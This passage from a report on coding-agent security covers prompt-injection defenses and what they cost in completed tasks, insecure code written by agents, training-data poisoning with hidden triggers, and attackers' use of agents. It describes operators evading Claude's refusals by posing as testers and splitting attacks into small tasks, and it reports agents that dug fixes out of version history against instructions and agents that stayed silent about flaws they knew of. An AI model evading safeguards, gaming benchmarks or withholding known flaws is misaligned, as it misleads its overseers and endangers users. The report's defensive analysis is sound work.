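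| The agent writes the credentials into a project file | U, maintainer only | The same, and the file keeps this label in later sessions |

The theft fails at the third step even if the model follows every planted instruction. But the rule would also block a harmless comment at that point, because Flowsh doesn't check whether the credentials influenced the comment.

The rule still lets the agent edit the date code while its context is untrusted, so a hostile issue can still lead it to write a security flaw. Flowsh also gives each website a single label, so if a company allows GitHub to receive its private code, Flowsh can't distinguish the company's repository from an attacker's. Copilot's firewall had the same gap. Costa and colleagues' guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer might still learn a little from which tools the agent calls.

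Choi and colleagues found that forged data can get past defenses that stop planted instructions, so labels showing where data came from must be correct. A harness that tracks origins therefore has to label a comment's author separately from its text, and must not let the model infer the author from the text.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table compares completion rates with and without each defense. The first row covers simulated office work in AgentDojo, and the others cover coding or command-line tasks.

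| Design and model | Completed without the defense | Completed with it | Attack success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 0% |
| Strict separation, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed list of values, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Twin Agent, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 0%, or 4.7% when attackers adapted |
| Flowsh with approvals, GPT-6.2 Sol | 77.5% | 67.8% | Not measured on these tasks |
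| Flowsh without approvals, GPT-6.2 Sol | 77.9% | 61.8% | Not measured on these tasks |

The CaMeL figures come from Hu and colleagues, who allowed it fewer retries than its creators did. The original completion rate was about 35%, so the reduction in retries explains only a small part of the loss.

Twin Agent seems to have few drawbacks by comparison, although it costs about twice as much to run. When the researchers optimized short malicious hints and forced the reading model to forward them, the acting model carried out the attack in 11 of 232 cases. None of the 11 attacks succeeded again in five repeat runs each, but an attacker who can file many issues needs only one to succeed.

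Costa and colleagues found that an agent under flow policies completed more tasks when untrusted text was hidden from the model as well as labeled. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 93.3% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Enforcing the policies cut completion to 20%, because one untrusted message was enough to block most later actions. Hiding untrusted values in variables raised completion to 47.6%. The policies stopped every attack in the test with or without the variables.

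Flowsh's results are the most relevant to current coding agents. Kim and colleagues used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, to compare Flowsh with a sandbox that allowed everything but asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the sandbox. Flowsh had a lower completion rate, but much of that gap may be fixable, because 21 of its 86 failed runs needed a background program such as a server, and the prototype stops all programs when a command ends.

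However, the researchers labeled all of the Terminal-Bench files as trusted and public, so these tasks never combined untrusted text with private data. Their 17 office and research tasks, which included sorting software issues, were a harder test. When a task required both untrusted and private data, Flowsh completed 21 of 27 runs with approvals and 6 of 27 without them.

The attack results are stronger because the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model produced as soon as planted text entered its context. None of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh without approvals, compared with all 51 against the permissive sandbox. A better-written attack wouldn't change this result, but a wrong label or a fault in Flowsh could.

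Tracking also takes time, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) identifies as a practical obstacle. Each Flowsh command took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the permissive sandbox. Whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer, a delay many developers would probably accept in exchange for fewer prompts.

### Narrow tokens and separate identities

Teams can limit the credentials they give agents without waiting for such designs to reach commercial products. They can restrict a token to one repository, set an expiry time and allow only the actions the agent needs. The bug-fixing agent needs to create a branch and open a pull request, but not to publish releases or change the project's settings.

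Giving a token a short lifetime helps mainly against delayed misuse. A one-hour token would probably have been useless to the person who published a malicious version of Cline eight days after the flaw became public. But a hijacked agent can use a token within seconds, so a short lifetime offers little protection if the token grants too much access.

Keeping the token away from the agent is safer still. A separate program, called a broker, can hold it and accept only specific requests, such as opening a pull request in the date library's repository. Planted text could still cause the agent to ask for a bad pull request, but the agent would have no token to leak. A proposal by Project Navi, a small company, puts the agent, the broker and a privileged program that carries out approved actions in three separate containers. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, an existing tool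 that blocks access to sensitive files and keeps credentials out of the agent's memory. The tool works on developers' own machines but isn't designed for long-running remote agents.

Each agent should also have its own account. If an agent acts through the maintainer's account, its actions appear in the logs as the maintainer's, and stopping it may mean locking the maintainer out. With a separate account, the team can give the agent fewer rights and revoke them without affecting anyone else. But the account shows only which agent acted, so the team still needs session logs to find out whose text prompted the action.

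NIST is considering how existing identity standards could apply to agents. On February 5, 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project to demonstrate such standards in practice. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the paper covers how organizations should identify agents, verify their identities and control their access to company systems. It also discusses audit records and prompt injection.

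The paper received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Drawing on these comments, NIST wrote that many of the problems have troubled identity management for decades. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now summarizes the comments and invites feedback as new material appears. A team that wants to limit its agents' access this year will have to rely on existing standards and its vendors' settings.

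### Splitting tasks that need all three conditions

Developers could object, with some evidence, that these limits rule out ordinary coding work. To fix a reported bug in private code, an agent needs the report, the code and a way to submit the fix, which together meet Willison's three conditions. Agents solved no bugs under strict separation, and Flowsh performed poorly without approvals when tasks combined private and untrusted data.

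But a task that needs all three conditions can be split so that no single session has all of them. For the date library, a first session could read the issue and write the fix in a container with only public code and no credentials. After the maintainer has reviewed the fix, an ordinary script could open the pull request, using a token with narrow permissions. The agent can still do nearly all of its usual work, and the session that reads the stranger's text has no secrets an attacker could steal.

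Private code is harder to handle this way. The results from Jacob and colleagues suggest that about a third of the successful fixes would be lost if one model read the report and passed only fixed values to another. A developer could instead write a short description of the bug, which takes a few minutes but doesn't scale to hundreds of reports. An agent may also need to search the web when it encounters an unfamiliar error partway through debugging, and the search query could contain private code.

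When a task has to mix private code with text from strangers, human approval is the remaining option. Flowsh required about 2.5 approvals per completed task when the data was both private and untrusted, few enough for a developer to read each one carefully. But Kim and colleagues simulated an ideal approver who rejected every attack, whereas most of the testers in Anthropic's commissioned experiment approved a dangerous command. Nobody has yet tested whether people decide better when the prompt shows which private data would leave and where it would go. Until someone does, teams should split tasks wherever they can and reserve approvals for those that can't be split.

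## Security flaws in the code agents write

A coding agent with no access to secrets or the network can still write a program that attackers can break into. Sandboxes and access tokens with limited permissions don't prevent this, because the damage occurs later, on the computers that run the finished program.

### Why working code can be insecure

Suppose the date library also has a website, and the maintainer asks an agent for a page where visitors can download calendar files by name. The agent writes this Python function:

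```python
def download(name):
    return (CALENDARS / name).read_bytes()
```

The maintainer's test requests an existing calendar and receives it. But a file name can include a reference to the parent folder, so a visitor can step out of the calendar folder and read other files on the server, such as the one that holds the database password. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal. The corrected version works out where the file really is and refuses anything outside the calendar folder:

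```python
def download(name):
    folder = CALENDARS.resolve()
    path = (folder / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(folder):
        raise PermissionError("File not available")
    return path.read_bytes()
```

Both versions look the same to honest visitors and pass the maintainer's test, and the maintainer's request didn't mention other files. Requests and tests usually cover what a program should do for honest users, but its security depends on blocking what other users shouldn't be able to do.

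An agent that tests its own work can still miss security flaws. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks, which helped it find and fix a problem with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a setting that lets whoever wrote the file choose which program objects to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe setting for the same task.

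### How benchmarks measure secure coding

Research on this problem is older than coding agents. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the first GitHub Copilot, in which about 40% of security-relevant suggestions were vulnerable. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) cites an early user study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but believed it was more secure. Neither result is strong evidence about today's agents, which write far more code at a time and can run it.

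Newer benchmarks run functional tests and security tests on the same program. The main score is the share of tasks where the program passes both:

score = (1/*N*) × Σ *F*ᵢ*S*ᵢ

*N* is the number of tasks. *F*ᵢ is 1 if program *i* passes every functional test and 0 otherwise, and *S*ᵢ is the same for the security tests.

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks. If 160 of its programs work and 50 of those are also secure, the score is 50/200 = 25%. Researchers sometimes report the same result as the share of working programs that are insecure, which is 110/160 = 69%. Security tests alone would be a poor measure, because an agent that wrote no code would pass all of them.

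The better security tests attack the running program. For the download page, a test could put a marker file outside the calendar folder and try to fetch it. Fetching the file proves the flaw exists, but a program that passes may still be open to an attack that nobody tried, so these benchmarks tend to overstate how secure the code is.

The size of this effect depends on how thorough the tests are. BaxBench, a widely used benchmark, tests models on writing the server side of 28 web applications in up to 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote its attacks by hand. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new attacks for the same 28 applications, which more than doubled the number of programs flagged as insecure. Of the 71 new attacks the researchers audited, one was faulty.

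### What current agents score

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks that is closer to everyday agent work. Each task is based on a feature that developers of a real Python project wrote insecurely and later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, described it without mentioning security and asked an agent to write it again. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* extends the benchmark and tests newer agents. Endor Labs sells security products for software developers, so it benefits from alarm about insecure code.

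Wu and colleagues' benchmark, LSCBench, covers seven programming languages. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks of increasing size: filling in a function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project.

| Benchmark | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench, a harder successor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 36% |
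| SusVibes | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes, extended by Endor Labs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| SusVibes, extended by Endor Labs | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| SusVibes, extended by Endor Labs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| LSCBench | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25.1% |

The first two rows come from von Arx and colleagues. The newest SusVibes scores are from September 2026, when *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported the largest improvement between generations that Endor Labs had recorded for Codex. In a fourth benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best agent wrote correct and secure code in 23.8% of tasks.

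Agents are improving on both measures. About 79% of Claude Sonnet 4's working programs on SusVibes were insecure, compared with about 58% for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on the extended version. But a developer who accepted every program that passed the functional tests would still get more insecure programs than secure ones.

Some of the improvement on such benchmarks may come from memory, because the original fixes are public. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) found that some agents had reproduced these fixes from memory or found them in files left in the workspace. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* describes agents that searched a project's version history for the fix despite instructions not to. The company corrected the affected scores and cleared all 16 suspicious cases it checked for Astra.

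Every task in SusVibes and LSCBench concerns a place where a real project once had a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues chose harder cases, so the scores don't measure how much of the code agents write in general is insecure. Most changes to a date library, for example, carry much less risk. However, developers don't always know in advance which changes are risky.

### Which flaws agents miss

In LSCBench, the six models wrote working, secure code more often for some kinds of task than for others. Together, they succeeded in 34.3% of attempts at tasks involving memory safety (keeping a program from reading or writing the wrong part of memory). They succeeded in 24.3% of attempts at tasks involving path and file handling, a category that includes flaws like the one in the download page.

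Almost no attempt succeeded when the correct behavior depended on an unstated policy. Only 0.7% of attempts produced working, secure code when the task concerned which data to withhold, and only 2.4% did when it concerned which addresses a server should refuse to contact on a visitor's behalf. Wu and colleagues think agents often include checks such as length limits because they are part of writing good code, but rarely work out how someone might abuse the finished program.

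Even a strong agent can therefore write a download page that serves files only from the calendar folder but lets any visitor download the maintainers' private calendars. The agent can't determine from the code alone which calendars are private.

### Flaws copied from existing code

Agents read a project's existing code to learn its conventions, and they can copy its mistakes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured this with 20 tasks from five real C and C++ projects. In each task, they removed a section of code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked an agent to rewrite it. They made the same request in two versions of each project. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version and lacked it in the other.

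All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The rate of secure solutions fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91% to 42%. A solution counted as working if the project still built, which is a weaker check than the functional tests in other benchmarks.

The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, where agents wrote a new web application alongside unrelated existing ones. Secure existing applications raised the average score by 4.4 points compared with having none, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4. Agents seem to copy more from the surrounding code when they have to work with it. This could also explain why agents in LSCBench wrote code that was no less secure, and sometimes more secure, when they rebuilt a large part of a project than when they filled in a single function.

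Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. Many projects would consider this a sensible line for an instruction file, and it helps when the existing code is secure. A project with old flaws should fix them before asking agents to extend the code around them, because each copied flaw gives later agents another bad example.

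### Vulnerabilities in released software

Benchmarks use prepared tasks, so they can't show how many flaws reach users. Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab tries to count these flaws in its *Vibe Security Radar*. According to the lab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the tracker starts with a published vulnerability, finds the change that fixed it and traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them. If that earlier change carries the mark of an AI tool, language models check whether the AI-written code caused the vulnerability.

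Between May 2025 and March 24, 2026, the lab found 78 such vulnerabilities among 46,831 security advisories, and 43 of them were rated critical or high. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

The ratio of 78 to 46,831, about one in 600, likely understates the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. The lab could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, and many developers remove the marks that AI tools leave. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, a researcher at the lab, describes the count as a lower bound. Zhao gives the example of OpenClaw, a project that appears to be largely AI-written. It has more than 300 advisories, but the lab could confidently link only about 20 of them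 to AI.

The rising monthly count also doesn't show that AI-written code is getting less secure. Agents draft a growing share of all code, so the number of flaws traced to them would rise even if their code were as secure as before.

The benchmarks also don't show whether agents write less secure code than people. SusVibes consists of features that human developers got wrong the first time, so the original human versions would score zero. An agent that gets a third of these features right does better than the original developers did, but the benchmark leaves out the features that people wrote securely from the start. A fair comparison would require giving agents and experienced developers the same new tasks and testing their programs with the same attacks.

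### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

The flaws described so far are accidents, but an attacker could also use data poisoning to make a model write them. AI developers collect training data from public repositories, so the attacker could publish code there that pairs a flaw with a particular feature, called a trigger. For instance, the attacker could publish many programs that leave out the folder check whenever the code mentions a certain company's name. A model trained on them might then leave out the check when it writes download pages for that company, but include it for everyone else.

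A hidden trigger is hard to find by testing the model, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger is a company's name, for example, the model would score well on a benchmark that never mentions the company.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using larger datasets for larger models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for a poisoning attack to succeed at every model size.

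Poisoning a model with a fixed number of documents is much easier than controlling a certain percentage of its training data, which researchers had previously assumed was necessary. One person could publish 250 documents, whereas the number needed to reach a percentage would grow with the size of the model, because larger models learn from more text.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents can make a coding agent write vulnerable code. In the main experiment, the trigger made the models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than adding a subtle flaw to a working program. The models were also far smaller than those in current coding agents. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would first have to get them past the developer's filters.

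An attacker who wants to weaken one project could contribute insecure code to it, which is easier because it requires no access to training data. Sun and colleagues point out that a single insecure contribution can become a template for later agents, whether a careless developer or an attacker wrote it, but they did not test deliberate attacks.

Teams that use an agent can't inspect its training data, but they can test the code it writes. A test that tries to fetch a file from outside the calendar folder will catch the missing check, whether a trigger, a copied mistake or an oversight caused it.

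### Asking the agent for secure code

The simplest control is to mention security in the request. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code that is secure and "free of any plausible vulnerabilities." Other researchers gave agents more detailed instructions.

| Added instruction | Model and benchmark | Works, before and after | Works and is secure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence reminder | GPT-5.6 Sol, LSCBench | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% |
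| One-sentence reminder | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, LSCBench | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% |
| Identify likely weaknesses first | Claude Sonnet 4, SusVibes | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
| Avoid the weakness that the test checks | Claude Sonnet 4, SusVibes | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
| Relevant security requirements | Claude Opus 4.7, DualGauge | 42.4% → 33.9% | 20.3% → 30.5% |
| Relevant security requirements | Claude Opus 4.5, BaxBench | 93% → 75% | 61% → 64% |

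The reminder nearly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score with almost no overhead, and it raised the scores of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 by 16 and 17 points. A reminder is therefore worth including in every project's instruction file. But more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts still failed, and the reminder hardly helped with unstated policies, such as which data to withhold.

The gains on SusVibes look small partly because the agents already had a general security reminder in the baseline runs. Claude Sonnet 4 is also an old model, and newer models may benefit more from the same advice.

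The last two rows come from Farinha, who wrote a manual and gave the models security requirements from it. On DualGauge, a set of short Python tasks, the share of programs that passed all security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The change in the combined score was not statistically significant in either row, because fewer programs worked.

Some of these programs failed because they were too strict. One would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied, and another required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used a shorter one. A security team might prefer both programs. Others were broken, including one that rejected every valid input. Developers should therefore rerun the functional tests after adding security instructions and check whether each new failure comes from the code or the test.

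Security instructions also make agents less likely to copy existing flaws, but agents still copy some. When the surrounding code was insecure, a general security reminder raised the share of Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code from 42% to 68%. The share reached 100% when the surrounding code was secure.

### Static analysis and security tests

A static analyzer searches source code for risky patterns without running it. It could flag that the first version of the download function passes a visitor's text straight to a file operation. Analyzers are practical to run on every change, but von Arx and colleagues note that they miss flaws, raise false alarms and work better for some languages and frameworks than others. They are also unlikely to catch violations of an unstated policy, because no general pattern shows which calendars are private. The evidence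 on how many of the agents' flaws an analyzer would catch is weaker than the evidence for the other controls.

Security tests need to run the code rather than search its text, because they check what the program does when someone attacks it. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined an existing collection of tests and found that a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, built a system called SecGent that writes such tests automatically. It works as follows:

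1. SecGent searches MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses for the five entries most relevant to the task.
2. A testing agent writes one functional and one security test before any code exists. The tests then stay fixed.
3. A coding agent receives the task and the five entries, but not the tests, and writes the program.
4. If a test fails, the coding agent tries to repair the program. SecGent keeps a repair only if it improves one test result without making the other worse.

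The last rule prevents an agent from securing a program in a way that stops it from working properly. One task was to store a visitor's preferences in a web response header. A model that received security advice but no tests wrote code that blocked the attack but also rejected valid lists of languages. SecGent's code blocked only the characters that made the attack possible.

In an independent benchmark, 92.1% of the programs SecGent wrote with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed both kinds of test, about 6% better than Claude Code with the same model and a security-focused prompt. Across the models tested, the repair step improved the combined score by up to 6.7%, mostly by restoring lost functions. However, solutions in this benchmark average about ten lines, and LSCBench's tasks require far more code, so SecGent's result may not carry over to them.

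Generated tests also miss some flaws. Von Arx and colleagues' automatic attacks found many flaws that the human experts' tests had missed, but failed to detect 164 insecure programs that the experts' tests had caught. This was mostly because the attacks didn't check for passwords stored as plain text. A project that handles passwords or payments should add a few tests written by someone who knows how attackers target such systems.

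### Review by agents and people

Agents often recognize a flaw in their own code when asked. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable solutions from three agents and asked each agent whether its code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, but they had rarely mentioned it when they delivered the code. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

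A separate review step after each task therefore seems worth adding, and it takes only one more request. The experiment doesn't show how many flaws this step would remove, because the researchers didn't ask the agents to fix anything. They also asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the same question could produce many false alarms on sound code.

A different model might catch more flaws, since models don't all make the same mistakes. In LSCBench, the best of six models solved 25.1% of the tasks securely, while at least one of the six solved 44.0% securely. A team choosing among the six models' solutions could reach 44.0% only by picking a secure solution every time there was one. An attacker can also mislead an AI reviewer, as with the planted instruction file that made Claude overlook an unsafe token comparison.

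People can supply the knowledge agents lack most, of who should be allowed to do what, but reading code takes time. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced verified secure solutions for about $10 each, 47% less than Opus 5. Reviewing everything the model wrote in the same test would have cost roughly $7,800, because a reviewer can't tell which solutions are secure without reading them all. The review cost is Endor Labs' own estimate and covers only reading the code, not how many flaws reviewers would find.

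Teams can use this time better by doing part of the work before the agent starts. The date library's maintainer could write down that visitors may download only public calendars and only from one folder. Writing this rule takes a minute, gives the agent a policy it can't infer, and establishes what the security tests and the human reviewer should check. Reviewers can then spend more time on code that handles outside input, passwords or access rights, and less on changes such as the February 29 fix.

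## Coding agents in the hands of attackers

Attacking a system can involve the same technical work as testing its security. The date library's maintainer might have an agent try to fetch a file from outside the calendar folder as a security test, while a stranger might have an agent try the same thing on the live website as an attack. The agent may have no reliable way to find out who owns the server. Such attacks fall under the first of the two information security risks in NIST AI 600-1, which is that AI makes hacking easier.

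### How coding skill becomes hacking skill

Intruders do much of the same work as programmers. They read unfamiliar code, write small programs, run them and use the errors to figure out why they failed. A coding agent automates that cycle, so a beginner can get working attack code without being able to write or debug it. An experienced group mainly saves labor, because it can run agents against dozens of organizations at once.

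Developers can't easily leave this ability out of a good coding model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, says the ability is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI also measures the length of the security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take humans. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

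Attackers can also get a ready-made harness. Security professionals built programs such as Artex for authorized test attacks, and criminals now use them too. US and British agencies call these programs agentic offensive frameworks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

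Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests, and their software split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The operators chose the targets, and Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in. The operators then decided whether to use it. They also approved the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes.

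Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. This is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands by hand. The exact percentage is less certain, because Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work, and choosing a target can matter more than hours of scanning.

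Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Several security specialists doubted the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organizations can use to check their systems for the same attacker. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt." A consultant cited by The Stack rated it "90% Flex 10% Value."

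Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so the complaint about old techniques doesn't contradict its account. Anthropic's main claim was that the attacks took little human labor. The missing indicators of compromise are a more serious problem, because without them outsiders can't verify the number of victims, the share of automated work or who was responsible.

Later cases make the general picture more believable, though they don't confirm the percentage. Anthropic (2026) found that in most of the operations in its September 2026 threat report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group had an automated workflow that rebuilt the group's tools whenever security software detected them.

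### Britain's hardest test network

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

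The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger defenses and no planted attack route. A model had to gain administrative control of the research systems, starting without login credentials. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

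GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. By the Wilson method that Isbarov and colleagues used, 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, so luck doesn't explain the result on this network. The newer model was also faster and cheaper. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the fastest run.

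Both models did original research, forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

The conditions mostly favored the models. The table draws on *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) and *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026).

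| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Automated protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alerts | Easier; the test can't show whether a security team would have stopped the attack |
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Easier than for an ordinary customer |
| A network configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start | Easier; comparable to an attacker who already has a foothold |
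| A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the software lacked the latest patches | Easier |
| The models had no internet access | Harder, because they couldn't look anything up |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Mixed; there were fewer ways in but also less to search |

### What the result means for a defended company

AISI didn't measure whether the models could avoid detection, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a company whose staff monitor the network and respond, or how often those staff would stop it. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give alert staff time to notice the attack.

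The extra starting access makes the result less relevant to attacks from outside, but not to attacks that begin with a stolen token or a malicious package, where the intruder is already inside. A company that relies on a well-configured internal network to stop such an intruder should take the result seriously, because Zero Energy was better designed than many real networks and still failed every time.

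Commercial software was harder for the models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models had to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite."

### Safeguards on models and accounts

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under the framework, a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI believes its result supports the rating.

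The first safeguard is the model's refusal. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, five tries would give a user a 36% chance of at least one success with Astra and a 93% chance with Sol. So refusals need a second safeguard that detects repeated attempts. OpenAI monitors accounts, and the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

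Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts as it found them over ten days. It then improved its detection of hacking and started developing systems to recognize autonomous attacks earlier. Such monitoring can detect an attack only after it has begun, and the group had already broken into several organizations.

Thesis9 reports that OpenAI also limits the most permissive version of GPT-6.2 to approved security users, through a program called Daybreak, and that monitoring continues. Checking users' identities outside the conversation addresses the trick that worked on Claude in 2025, when attackers claimed to be security testers.

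None of this applies to a model that attackers run on their own computers. A developer can try to leave material about cyberattacks out of such a model's training data. But if AISI is right that hacking skill comes increasingly from general ability, this would probably remove only part of that skill.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes attackers' lower costs largely to freely available frameworks, combined with either capable open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Resellers weaken account checks because the vendor has verified the identity of someone other than the person using the model.

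Restrictions on models can also hurt defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written from the perspective of Cisco's security researchers, argues that restrictive models slow down teams responding to a live incident, while attackers use models without such limits. Trusted access programs are a reasonable answer for large security teams that apply in advance, but a small company may not have that access when it discovers an intrusion.

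### Containing an intrusion

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has responded to many incidents involving offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says these tools use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster and against more organizations. According to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026), the FBI promoted its own six-step program, Countershift, a day after CISA's November 30 alert.

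Much of CISA's advice is therefore familiar. It advises organizations to take systems off the public internet where they can, patch the riskiest flaws first, use login methods that resist phishing, and give each account and program only the permissions it needs. Dividing the network into segments limits how far an intruder can get from one compromised machine.

The advice on response applies more specifically to fast attackers. CISA wants organizations to authorize specific people to carry out containment measures that management has approved and staff have tested beforehand. A company with coding agents could let its on-call engineer revoke every agent's token and disconnect the build server without calling a manager first. If an attacker's agent needs an hour to move from one system to the next, it could take over the whole network while the engineer waits until morning for permission.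 Testing matters as much as approval. Cline acted within 30 minutes of its flaw becoming public but deleted the wrong token.

To detect attacks, CISA recommends looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Logs should go to a separate system, where an intruder can't alter them. The espionage group's several operations per second would be easy to spot this way. An attacker can slow an agent down to look more human, but then loses some of the speed advantage.

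CISA gives no figures on how often these measures stop an agent. There is good reason to expect them to help, because they limit attackers' access and the damage they can do, whatever tool they use. But a version of Zero Energy with an active security team would provide better evidence.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

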